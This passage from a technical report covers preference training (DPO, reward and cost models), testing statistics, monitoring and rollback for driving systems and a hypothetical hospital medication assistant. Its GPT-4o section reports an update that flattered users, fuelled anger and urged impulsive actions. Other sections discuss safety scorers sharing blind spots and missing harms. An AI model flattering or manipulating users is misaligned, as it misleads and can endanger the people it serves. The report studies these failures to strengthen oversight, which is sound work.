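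With only 8,192 paths, the partition function that DPO was designed to avoid is easy to compute. Shang and colleagues therefore first train the policy to match a target distribution directly:

$$p(a) \propto \text{Sim}(a)^{0.1} \times \text{PDMS}(a)$$

where $\text{Sim}(a)$ measures how close path $a$ is to the one a human driver took. This resembles the optimal RLHF policy, with similarity to the human path in place of the reference model.

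Iterative DPO then deals with dangerous paths that look human. In an emergency stop, for example, a path that ends a little beyond the human driver's may hit the car in front, while one that ends a little short is safe. For each scene, the method samples 1,024 paths from the policy and chooses the one with the best combined score. The rejected path is the most human-like of those with a PDMS below 0.3. Training drew on about 103,000 recorded scenes, and about 12,000 others served as the test:

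| Training | PDMS | NC | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 88.8 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| DPO, best path against worst | 89.3 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| DPO, best path against human-like unsafe path | 90.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 |
| Human driver | 94.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Choosing the rejected paths carefully accounts for more than half of the 1.2-point gain. A medical developer could try the same idea by pairing a good answer with a fluent, plausible one that contains a dangerous dose, but their similarity might cause likelihood displacement.

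However, PDMS was used both to build the training pairs and to grade the result. The test shows that the gain carries over to new scenes, but neither the training pairs nor the grades reflect dangers that PDMS doesn't measure. The other vehicles in this simulation also don't react to the car.

Shang and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what happens next. On 220 routes in a different simulator, their policy completed 30.6% without a violation or timeout, compared with 30.0% for the best rival, a difference of one or two routes. They did not report a closed-loop result for the policy before DPO, so the test doesn't show whether DPO helped.

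### Other driving methods and robots

*DriveReferee* (2026) builds its pairs in a similar way. The winner is the path that passes a geometric check with the largest safety margin, and the loser is the failing path that most resembles an expert's driving. The method uses these margins only to compare paths on the same map, not to certify that a path is safe. It can't compute the exact probability of a path, so its loss only approximates DPO's. The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum therefore does not apply directly.

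Preference training may need to be combined with imitation of human driving. *VL-DPO* (2026) used a model that reads both images and text to label up to 11 preference pairs per scene. Training on these labels alone raised a score based on human ratings from 7.29 to 7.44, but the average distance from the human driver's path grew from 3.1 to 3.8 metres. Imitating the path that people rated best did better on both measures. Adding DPO on human preferences to imitation improved both further, to a score of 8.01 and a distance of 2.7 metres. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also warns that preference training can be unstable on its own, and combines a related method with direct training on the reward.

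Rare hazards remain rare even in simulated data. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) collected 51,124 rankings in one simulated town, of which only 3.1% involved pedestrians and 2.7% red lights. To emphasise these scenes, the method sets $\beta$ to 0.35, compared with 0.12 for normal driving. A higher $\beta$ strengthens the early updates but makes the optimal policy's preferences milder. A reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the better action by about 64 at $\beta = 0.12$ but by only about 4 at $\beta = 0.35$. With long enough training, the higher setting could therefore weaken the policy's preferences in pedestrian and red-light scenes.

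A rule-based scorer can also be useful after training. *MILD* (2026) describes a validator that builds preference pairs from driving rules and can then block unsafe outputs in use. The rules won't drift as a learned score might, but the validator will miss the same hazards in training and in use.

Work on robots often relies on human correction. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes APO, a method that uses feedback from people assisting a robot to penalise movements likely to fail. This feedback comes from a physical task, but collecting it takes more human effort than running a simulator.

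### Live use and outcomes

None of the five main studies, by Hein, Seethakantha, Savage, Liu, Shang and their colleagues, reports live deployment, patient outcomes or driving on public roads. The closest they come is having clinicians review summaries and plans based on real patients' records.

Past records can't fill this gap by themselves. Liu and colleagues measured whether a model agreed with the physician's plan, not whether the patient became pregnant or suffered a complication. Even with those outcomes, the records would show only what happened under the treatment each patient received, not how that patient would have responded to a different dose recommended by the model.

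*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes TakeAD, a method that builds preference pairs from moments when an expert takes over from the driving system. A hospital could collect similar pairs whenever a clinician corrects a model's draft, but they would cover only the errors the clinician notices.

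## Choosing an arrangement for a critical use

None of these trials compared all the arrangements, so a developer has to choose by weighing what each one requires and how it fails.

| Arrangement | Models to train | Models to run in service | Fresh labels needed | Delay per answer | Dependence on the scorer's accuracy | What a reviewer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | Policy | Policy | None after the first pairs | None | None | Pairs and labels |
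| Reward model on stored pairs | Policy, reward model | Policy | None after the first pairs | None | Moderate | Pairs, labels and scores |
| Reward model on new answers | Policy, reward model | Policy | Machine labels every round, with human checks | None | High, and errors build up | Each round's answers and scores, if saved |
| Cost model | Policy, cost model, often a reward model | Policy | Safe or unsafe marks | None | High for harms it misses | Harm scores and the limit |
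| Run-time scorer | Scorer | Policy, scorer | Labelled answers for calibration | From milliseconds to many times the normal wait | High, since missed harms reach users | Score and decision for each answer |

Developers can combine these arrangements, but their computing requirements add up. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO training holds two models in memory (the policy and the reference model), while classic RLHF holds four. If developers use the reward model only to score stored pairs, they can unload it before DPO begins, so the number stays at two.

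A run-time scorer is the only one of these additions that developers can correct without retraining the policy. If a regulator withdraws a drug, developers can add a rule the same day to block answers that recommend it.

The table does not cover whether the parts make the same mistakes, what to retest after a change, or how much a score explains.

### Errors that several parts share

Suppose a cost model misses a share $p$ of dangerous answers and a run-time scorer misses a share $q$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

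$$pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

With $p = q = 10\%$ and independent errors, 1% of dangerous answers pass both. At a correlation of 0.56, 6% do.

That correlation is realistic for leading models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each model picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

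The errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. If a second scorer missed 30% of dangerous answers but its errors had this low correlation with the first scorer's, 4% of dangerous answers would get past both. It would therefore add more protection than the stronger scorer with correlated errors, though it might also flag more safe answers. These correlations come from general preference data, so a hospital would have to measure its own.

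Parts of a system can make the same errors because the same people labelled their data. The same ten pharmacists might label the preference pairs, mark answers for the cost model and calibrate the run-time scorer. If none of the pharmacists knows that St John's wort can weaken a transplant drug, all three parts may treat advice to take both as safe. A test set labelled by the same pharmacists would not reveal the problem.

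A DPO model and a reward model built on the same base model can share its biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data with identical settings, and used them to score single-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma version did, and ranked words about love and relationships lower. Narrowing the gap took about 100,000 preference pairs, and reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed after that many. A reward model trained on a hospital's 5,000 expert pairs would probably keep some of its base model's leanings, although this experiment measured values and not medical knowledge.

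Buying from a different company is weak protection against shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did accurate models in general. When one Google model and one model from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

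A different kind of scorer may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with the commercial scorer Jev. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when they had instructions intended to prevent some of them. (Disagreement among the human raters may account for part of this, since a disputed label can make a reasonable verdict look like an error.)

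Even a low average correlation can mislead. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on pairs where a group of judges with a similar bias already favoured the other answer. As they raised the share of reversed labels to 20%, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the judges look more independent. But the judges also chose the wrong winner more often on pairs where at least three quarters of them agreed. A developer should therefore also count how many known dangerous answers pass every check. If none of 300 passes, the joint miss rate is probably below 1%.

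Judges can also agree on wrong labels, which then enter the training data. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues trained small policies with DPO on pairs that had passed a consensus filter. When at least 20% of the labels were wrong, the policies had smaller margins on held-out pairs, but their ranking accuracy did not change measurably.

### Retesting after a change

Replacing one part can invalidate tests of the others. The mechanisms suggest the following minimum:

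| Part replaced | What to redo |
|---|---|
| Annotators or labelling instructions | New labels, the models trained on them, and all later tests |
| Reward model | Soft labels, policy training and the run-time threshold |
| Policy's base model | Policy training, the run-time threshold and the count of joint misses |
| Cost model | Any training that used its scores, the run-time threshold and the count of joint misses |
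| Run-time scorer | The threshold, the count of joint misses and the estimate of referrals |
| Drug list or treatment guideline | Fixed rules, and every stored label that concerns the affected drugs |

A new reward model needs this work even if it ranks every pair as the old one did. If it doubles the gap between two scores from 1 to 2, the soft label rises from 73% to 88%, and the policy learns a stronger preference. Benchmark accuracy would not show this change. It also would not show the differences that Christian and colleagues found, because several of their Llama and Gemma reward models did well on the same benchmark.

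A new policy needs a new run-time threshold even if the scorer is the same, because the scorer may recognise the new policy's mistakes less often. Hossain and colleagues recommend recalibrating a group of judges when its members or its task change. Recalibration took about 100 trusted labels for the methods they tested, which is enough to choose a voting rule but far too few to estimate the rate of a rare harm.

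Keeping the parts separate saves some work, because a developer who replaces only the run-time scorer can keep the policy and its training records. But if an outside company hosts the scorer and updates it without notice, the hospital's threshold may stop working even though the hospital has changed nothing. The contract should fix the scorer's version to prevent this.

### What a score can explain

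Developers can store an explicit reward model's version and scores, then run a new version on the same answers and list every verdict that changed. An investigator can make the same comparison years after an accident. The policy's implicit reward is harder to use this way, because each round of training changes both the policy and its scores.

A reviewer cannot tell from a score of 2.3 whether the reward model gave credit for the correct dose or for the bullet points. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained language models to explain such scores and tested each explanation by rewriting answers. If the explanation was that the reward model gave higher scores for specific warnings, adding one to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing one from the higher-scoring answer should lower it.

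Only 38% to 48% of the explanations passed both tests, even after the researchers trained the explainers on results from earlier tests. Some failures may reflect clumsy rewriting. Still, if a hospital attached these explanations to its safety records, it could not support many of them.

A pharmacist can use the same method without an explainer, by changing 5 milligrams to 50 in an otherwise identical answer and checking whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the reward model is not a useful check on that dose, however well it ranks other answers.

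### A design for medication questions

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that answers outpatients' questions about their medicines. The following hypothetical design has four parts, which no trial has tested together.

**Training on expert pairs.** Pharmacists compare answers to real questions, and a reward model trained on their choices softens the labels using DP3O. With $\alpha = 0.7$, if the reward model gives the pharmacist's choice a probability of only 40%, the target is

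$$0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.82$$

The pharmacist's preference weakens but does not reverse. Pairs that involve a serious hazard keep $\alpha = 1$, so the reward model cannot weaken the preferences in those pairs.

This arrangement softens the labels because one pharmacist's vote is noisy. It uses stored pairs because specialists can read them all before training, whereas iterative DPO would rely on the reward model to rate answers that no pharmacist had seen. In Zhang and colleagues' small experiment, softening added about 40 minutes of training.

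Some chosen answers should ask the user for missing information. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) presents a scenario in which a 23-year-old woman asks whether retinoid treatment for acne is safe, and illustrates how a language model could help a patient add key safety information to a prompt. Some retinoids cause severe birth defects, so a good answer depends on whether she could become pregnant. If the prompt omits this, a reward model given only the prompt and answer cannot supply it.

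*PLC-DPO* (2026) avoids training a separate reward model. It treats each label as possibly correct, reversed or a tie, uses the policy's own margin to estimate which applies, and adjusts the loss to match. The drawback is that the policy's margin then affects which of the experts' corrections are trusted. A hospital with few preference pairs could instead ask three pharmacists to vote on the doubtful ones.

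**A separate cost model.** A second group of pharmacists marks answers safe or unsafe and rates how severe the harm would be. The developer trains a cost model on these labels and never uses an answer above a cost limit as the chosen one in a pair, so helpfulness cannot compensate for a dangerous dose. Hospital staff can tighten the limit without new helpfulness labels, though they would have to retrain the policy.

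The pharmacists must mark harmful refusals as unsafe, and if both answers in a pair are unsafe, a pharmacist writes a safe one. For a fixed data set, it is cheaper to use the pharmacists' marks directly than to train a cost model, but the hospital would then need new marks for every new batch of answers.

**Checks before release.** The first check uses fixed rules to compare each drug name, dose and known interaction with the hospital's formulary, its list of approved medicines. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* used China's pharmacist licensing exam and found that several models invented drug names, doses or side effects when questions were obscure. A lookup can catch an invented name without evaluating the rest of the answer.

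A run-time scorer then checks what the rules cannot. Methotrexate for arthritis is normally taken weekly, and taking it daily can be fatal. Telling a patient to "make up the missed doses over the next few days" might give a rule no number to check. The scorer has a different base model and different annotators from the cost model, and the developer never uses it to choose training pairs. Before adopting the scorer, the developer counts how many dangerous answers both it and the cost model miss.

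The cheapest substitute is to reuse the cost model at this stage, which needs no new training. However, it would miss many of the errors that survived training, and more rules may be a better use of the money.

Answers that fail a check and questions the assistant cannot answer go to a pharmacist. If an overdose is possible, the case bypasses the queue and the patient immediately sees the emergency number. The number of referrals depends mainly on how often the checks flag safe answers, so the hospital must consider its staffing when it sets the threshold.

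The pharmacist will also make mistakes. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, a reviewer judged 16% of a model's 50 answers to radiation oncology questions potentially harmful, compared with 13% of 150 answers from clinical experts. The difference was not statistically significant. The hospital should have a second pharmacist review the referrals that could cause the gravest harm. If it can't staff a referral queue, it can show the patient the approved leaflet and the pharmacy's telephone number. This is safer than releasing the doubtful answer, but it leaves the patient waiting.

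### The case for a simpler system

The hospital has to calibrate, monitor and defend each extra model in this design. DPO alone may be enough if the questions are narrow and the pharmacists agree on the answers. Xiao and colleagues consider DPO best suited to well-defined tasks with clear preferences and limited computing resources, but weak on prompts unlike its training data. When labels are already accurate, as in NVIDIA's comparison, soft labels may add nothing. The hospital might benefit more from spending the money for a reward model on a third pharmacist's opinion.

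Reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers is another option for dose calculations, though not for most medical advice. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, credit this approach with improving mathematical and logical reasoning. But a calculator that can verify a dose can usually compute it too, so the assistant could call the calculator instead of being trained this way.

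A narrower system could answer only from approved leaflets. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, 62 health professionals rated instructions without knowing which model had written them:

| Model | Median score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.0 | 88.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, with leaflets | 79.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, without leaflets | 66.5 |

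The small model with leaflets was not clearly worse than ChatGPT, but the result was borderline ($P = 0.05$). It was also not clearly better than the same model without leaflets ($P = 0.44$). The stronger argument for leaflets is that a reviewer can compare each answer with its source. If the system shows the approved text word for word, the safety argument depends only on whether it found the right leaflet and whether the leaflet answers the question.

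The hospital should also measure its current model before adding anything. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a scoping review, cites one study in which 18% of AI-generated discharge summaries had potentially harmful safety issues, and another in which ChatGPT answered only half of drug information questions correctly. Both studies tested older models, and their results don't show how much a hybrid pipeline would improve a current one.

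The narrow system's main drawback is that it can't answer some questions. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 questions a day and the leaflets cover 80% of them. Pharmacists then handle 200 referrals, which takes about 17 hours at five minutes each. If the hybrid refers 50, they need about four hours. The hybrid therefore saves roughly 12 hours of pharmacists' time a day, minus whatever they spend labelling answers, recalibrating thresholds and retesting the extra models.

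## Testing before release and monitoring in service

Whichever system it chooses, the hospital needs evidence that the system is safe enough before patients use it, and has to notice if the system stops being safe enough. Tests before release can reveal common failures and put an upper bound on the rate of rare ones. Monitoring in service can find failures that the tests missed, and new ones that appear when patients' questions, the medicines or the software change.

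### What a clean test can show

If a system gives a harmful answer with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent test questions produce no harmful answers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Supporting the Sizewell B target of one failure in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials. A single harmful answer raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and supporting the same claim then takes about 47,000 questions.

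A system has to be much safer than its target to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate of harmful answers is exactly one in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of answering 30,000 questions without a harmful answer, compared with 74% if the rate is one in 100,000.

The rule also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose a developer writes 300 questions and rewords each one 100 times. Answers to different wordings of a question tend to be right or wrong together, so the 30,000 results are worth fewer independent ones:

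$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of wordings per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. If $\rho = 0.5$, the effective sample size is 594, and a test with no failures supports a failure rate below about one in 200.

The questions must also come from the conditions of use. Patients misspell drug names and leave out their other medicines, and a set of exam questions would not include such cases. Even with realistic questions, the bound applies only to the overall failure rate. If 2% of the 30,000 questions concern children's doses, a clean result on those 600 again supports an upper bound of only about one in 200 on the failure rate for that group.

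The hospital could collect realistic questions by running the assistant in the background while pharmacists keep answering patients themselves. At 1,000 questions a day, this would take a month. Grading the answers at three minutes each would take 1,500 hours, which is close to a pharmacist's working year.

Testing the policy and the checks separately can still take many trials when the policy rarely gives harmful answers. If the policy gives a harmful answer less than once in 1,000 attempts, and the checks miss fewer than one in ten of those answers, patients receive fewer than one in 10,000. Showing the first rate takes about 3,000 trials without a harmful answer, and showing the second takes about 30 harmful answers, all of them caught. But those 30 must come from ordinary use, and at one in 1,000 it would take 30,000 attempts to collect them. Red-teamers can provoke harmful answers much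 faster, although the checks may recognise provoked answers more easily.

### Why the reward model cannot be the judge

Someone has to decide which of the test answers are harmful. If the judge recognises only a share $s$ of the harmful ones, a clean test supports a weaker claim:

$$p < \frac{3}{s\,n}$$

If pharmacists who recognise 80% of harmful answers find none in 30,000 trials, the result supports the claim that fewer than one in 8,000 answers are harmful. The reward model that labelled the training pairs would do much worse than the pharmacists, because training removes most of the harmful answers that it can recognise. In the earlier example, it caught 28% of those that remained, which would weaken the claim to one in 2,800. If it caught none, the policy would pass the test no matter how dangerous it was. The reward model's accuracy on older answers can't show how many of the remaining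 harmful answers it would catch.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raises a related concern about medical devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It asks manufacturers whether errors in their reference standard, the judgements they treat as correct, are independent of the device's errors or positively correlated with them. Pharmacists who labelled the training pairs are therefore a poor choice to provide the reference standard too, since the policy may have learned their mistakes.

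The hospital should instead use pharmacists who took no part in the labelling and cannot see the scores. To estimate $s$, it can mix known harmful answers into the test and count how many the pharmacists catch. The reward model can still help by selecting extra answers for them to read. A harmful answer found this way counts against the system, but a lack of flagged answers is weak evidence of safety.

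### Setting the rules before the test

A pass is weaker evidence of safety when a developer has tested several candidates. If ten candidate systems each have a true failure rate of exactly one in 10,000, and each takes a fresh test of 30,000 questions, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. A developer who reports only that pass claims much more than the tests support.

FDA recommends several rules that limit this problem. The manufacturer keeps the test data away from everyone developing the model and writes down the pass marks before testing. If a change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may repeat the test only if an investigation finds that the failure was unrelated to the planned change. FDA also asks how the manufacturer protects a test set that developers use more than once, because they can learn about its contents from the results.

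Testers should compare each update with the original version as well as the previous one. Suppose a hospital accepts any update whose harm rate is at most 10% higher than the previous version's. Five updates could each pass this test and together raise the harm rate by 61%.

A test of representative questions will contain few of the most dangerous cases, so the hospital needs some narrower tests as well. For the medication assistant, they might be:

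| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Known hazards, ten attempts at each question | No dangerous answer reaches the user on any attempt |
| Correct answers altered to contain a tenfold dose | The checks block every altered answer |
| Possible overdoses | The emergency number appears every time |
| Harmless questions | Refusals and referrals stay within what the pharmacists can handle |
| Questions with and without a patient's mistaken belief | The medical advice stays the same |

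All of these tests must use the complete system that patients will use, with the same threshold, fixed rules and written instructions to the model. Testing the policy alone would give little information about how often harmful answers reach patients.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can do well in tests and still need to be withdrawn. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

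OpenAI had trained the model with reinforcement learning on a combination of reward signals, not with DPO. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes to memory and data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

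A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 3 points and a flattering one 2, while user ratings give them 1 and 4. If user ratings have a weight of $w$ and the primary reward has the rest, the combined scores are

$$\text{honest} = 3 - 2w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 2 + 2w$$

At $w = 0.2$, the honest answer scores 2.6 and the flattering answer 2.4, but at $w = 0.3$ the flattering answer scores higher by the same margin. In iterative DPO, this change would flip the label on every pair with these scores, because the loss depends only on which answer scored higher.

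OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run on stored questions, gave generally positive results. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. However, OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. A policy that had learned to please users at the expense of accuracy would probably do well in such a test.

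The release process included no test for sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The company released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

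OpenAI released the update and completely withdrew it in about five days. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's written instructions to reduce the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. OpenAI has since said that behavioural problems can block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the measurements look good.

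An A/B test is also too small to find rare harms. If a service with 100,000 queries a day gives a new version to 1% of users for a week, it collects 7,000 answers. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, there is a 50% chance that the trial contains no harmful answers.

### Signals in service

Medical devices that use AI have the same problem. In its *Request for Public Comment*, the FDA notes that developers evaluate many of them on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found no trusted standards for monitoring AI after release. Workshop participants were often unsure what to measure. A hospital therefore has to work out which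 signals to monitor from the ways its own pipeline can fail.

Changes in patients' questions are the earliest signal, because they can appear before any answer goes wrong. The hospital should track each high-risk topic separately, because a single measure of overall change can mislead. If questions about children's doses rise from 2% of the total to 6%, the KL divergence between the new mix of topics and the old one is about 0.03. If a flu season raises questions about colds from 10% to 20%, the divergence is about 0.04, but the danger is probably smaller.

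Reward and cost scores on live answers can change because patients are asking different questions or because someone has changed the software. To tell these apart, the hospital can put a fixed set of questions to the assistant every day, with random word choice switched off. If scores change on live answers but not on the fixed set, the questions have probably changed. If they change on both, an engineer should look for a new version of the policy, the scorer or the drug list. The share of answers just inside the cost limit is more informative than the average cost, because many harmless answers can keep the average low.

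The hospital can also track how often the implicit and explicit rewards disagree about which of two answers is better. The answers must be to the same question because neither reward has a common zero point across prompts. For a random sample of questions, the policy can generate a second answer that no patient sees. With 1,000 pairs a day and a usual disagreement rate of 35%, sampling alone gives the daily rate a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so a rise to 40% would stand out. If neither model has changed, the likely cause is a new kind of question. Computing the rate requires keeping the reference model available. The rate is untested as a warning of harm, so it is better suited to choosing answers for review than to justifying a rollback.

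A rise or fall in referrals or refusals can be a warning sign. More referrals may mean longer waits and tired reviewers. A fall is harder to interpret. If pharmacists usually find nine harmful answers a day among the referrals and then find only three, the policy may have become safer, or the scorer may be missing more of the policy's errors. Only a review of released answers can show which.

Reports of harm matter most, but they are slow and incomplete. If one harmful answer reaches patients every two days on average, as in the example with 100,000 queries, and people report one in 20 of them, the hospital receives a report about every 40 days. An alarm triggered by three reports in 30 days would go off by chance in 4% of 30-day periods. If the rate of harmful answers tripled, the alarm would fail to go off in 61% of those periods. The hospital should also collect near misses, such as a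 wrong dose that a patient noticed before taking it. The FDA suggests tracking errors too minor to count as adverse events, and recording adverse events separately for each version of the software.

### Auditing released answers

Reviewers should read the lowest-scoring released answers. They should also read a random sample of the rest, because a scorer can confidently pass harmful answers, as Jev did in Lee and colleagues' tests.

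The two samples need different weights, because each reviewed answer represents a different number of unreviewed ones. If $W_h$ is the share of released answers in group $h$, and reviewers find $k_h$ harmful answers among the $n_h$ they read, the estimated rate of harm is

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

Suppose a service releases 100,000 answers a day, and 2,000 of them score only just well enough for release. Reviewers read 500 answers with these results:

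| Group | Released | Reviewed | Harmful | Answers represented by each one reviewed | Estimated harmful answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring | 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| All others | 98,000 | 300 | 0 | 327 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is 20 harmful answers a day. Applying the unweighted rate of two harmful answers per 500 reviewed to all the day's answers gives 400, which is 20 times too high because the reviewers deliberately read more doubtful answers than a random sample would contain.

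The estimate of zero for the other group is very uncertain. By the rule of three, finding no harmful answers in a sample of 300 is compatible with a harm rate as high as 1%, or 980 harmful answers a day. If the daily sample contains no harmful answers for 100 days, this upper limit falls to about 10 a day. Updating the policy or the scorer restarts the count, so a team that updates the system every month cannot reach that limit at this rate of review.

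How to divide the reviewers' time depends on the purpose of the audit. To find harmful answers and fix their causes, reviewers should concentrate on low-scoring ones. To estimate the total rate as precisely as possible, the best number to review in each group is proportional to

$$W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

where $p_h$ is the group's harm rate. If that rate is 1% among the low-scoring answers and one in 100,000 among the others, 61% of the reviews should still come from the others. The low-scoring answers are 1,000 times as likely to be harmful, but there are far fewer of them.

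Reviewers should read both kinds of answer in random order without seeing the scores, since a good score could make them less careful. Mixing in known harmful answers, as before, makes it possible to measure how many the reviewers miss. At three minutes per answer, 500 reviews a day take 25 hours of reviewer time.

Audits also require the hospital to keep records of patients' questions, which creates a privacy risk. Rao and colleagues note that timestamps and details of activity can identify people even after their names are removed. The hospital can limit access and delete answers that reviewers did not select, but if it deletes them too soon, it can't find other patients who received the same bad advice.

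### Alarms and the people who act on them

An alarm threshold has to balance missed changes against false alarms. A common choice is to raise an alarm when a daily figure is more than three standard deviations above its usual level. If the figure follows a normal distribution, this causes a false alarm about once every two years. But a hospital that tracks five signals for each of 20 topics makes 100 checks a day and would have a false alarm about once a week.

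Slow changes need a different kind of alarm, because no single day may look unusual. A cumulative sum adds up small excesses over time:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

Here $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which refusals on day $t$ exceed their usual level, and the alarm goes off when $S_t$ passes 5. If refusals rise permanently by one standard deviation, this alarm takes about 10 days on average to detect the change, while the three-deviation limit would take about 44 days with a similar rate of false alarms. Both calculations assume that the days are independent, so the hospital should first remove regular patterns such as busy Mondays.

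Rao and colleagues heard from workshop participants that it was often unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. The hospital should decide this before release. For the medication assistant, reasonable starting values might be:

| Signal | Alarm | Who acts | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk topic | Its share of questions doubles for a week | Audit pharmacist | Review more answers on that topic |
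| Fixed daily questions | A released answer becomes a blocked one, or the reverse | Engineer on call | Stop all updates and find what changed |
| Disagreement between rewards | Three standard deviations above normal for two days | Model developer | Send the disputed answers to the audit |
| Referrals or refusals | The cumulative sum passes 5 in either direction | Duty pharmacist | Check a sample and adjust staffing |
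| Potentially lethal answer | One confirmed case from an audit or a report | Duty pharmacist | Block that advice with a fixed rule and look for other patients who received it |
| Repeated harm | Two confirmed cases in a week's random audit | Safety officer | Roll back the system |

The last alarm is based on the target rate. A random audit of 300 answers a day covers 2,100 a week. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, two or more would turn up in only about one week in 50. A single harmful answer is much more likely and doesn't show that the overall rate has changed. But it may have injured someone, so the pharmacist still has to act on it.

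The safety officer needs the authority to roll back an update without asking the people who wanted it. OpenAI's managers gave encouraging numbers more weight than some testers' vague doubts about an update. In a hospital, an unnecessary rollback usually causes some inconvenience, while delaying a necessary one exposes more patients to a bad version. If the previous version is also faulty, the safety officer should switch to approved leaflets and the pharmacy's telephone number instead.

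### Rolling back the policy and the scorer together

A release threshold is specific to one scorer and one policy, so restoring only some of these parts to an earlier version can make the system less safe. Suppose the old cost model blocked answers with a cost above −4.6, which corresponds to a 1% chance that an annotator would mark them unsafe. The new cost model's scores are double the old ones, so its threshold is −9.2. If an engineer restores the old threshold but keeps the new cost model, the system releases answers with up to a 9% chance of being marked unsafe.

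Restoring the policy without its scorer is also risky. Developers may have tested the new scorer only on the new policy's mistakes, so it could miss errors that the old policy makes. The hospital should therefore store the policy, the scorer, the threshold, the written instructions and the generation settings as one release with a single version number.

Fixed rules and drug lists are an exception. If a regulator withdrew a drug yesterday, restoring last month's rules would let the assistant recommend it again. Engineers need to keep the current rules when they restore an older release, and test the combination in advance.

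Operators should keep the previous release loaded and ready to run, and regularly practice switching to it. OpenAI took about a day to restore its earlier model because it wanted to keep the service stable. During such a switch, a hospital running a medication assistant could refer users with any question to pharmacists or leaflets. It would need this fallback for the first release anyway, since there is no earlier version to restore.

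After a rollback, conversations that began under the bad version still contain its answers, and the restored policy may build on them, so the hospital should end those conversations. It should also warn patients who received dangerous advice. Answers and ratings from that period should be kept out of the next round of training, because iterative DPO could otherwise train the same fault into the next policy.

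If another company hosts the model, the hospital may not be able to restore an earlier version, so its contract should require that company to keep the previous version available for a fixed period after each update.

### Legal duties in the European Union

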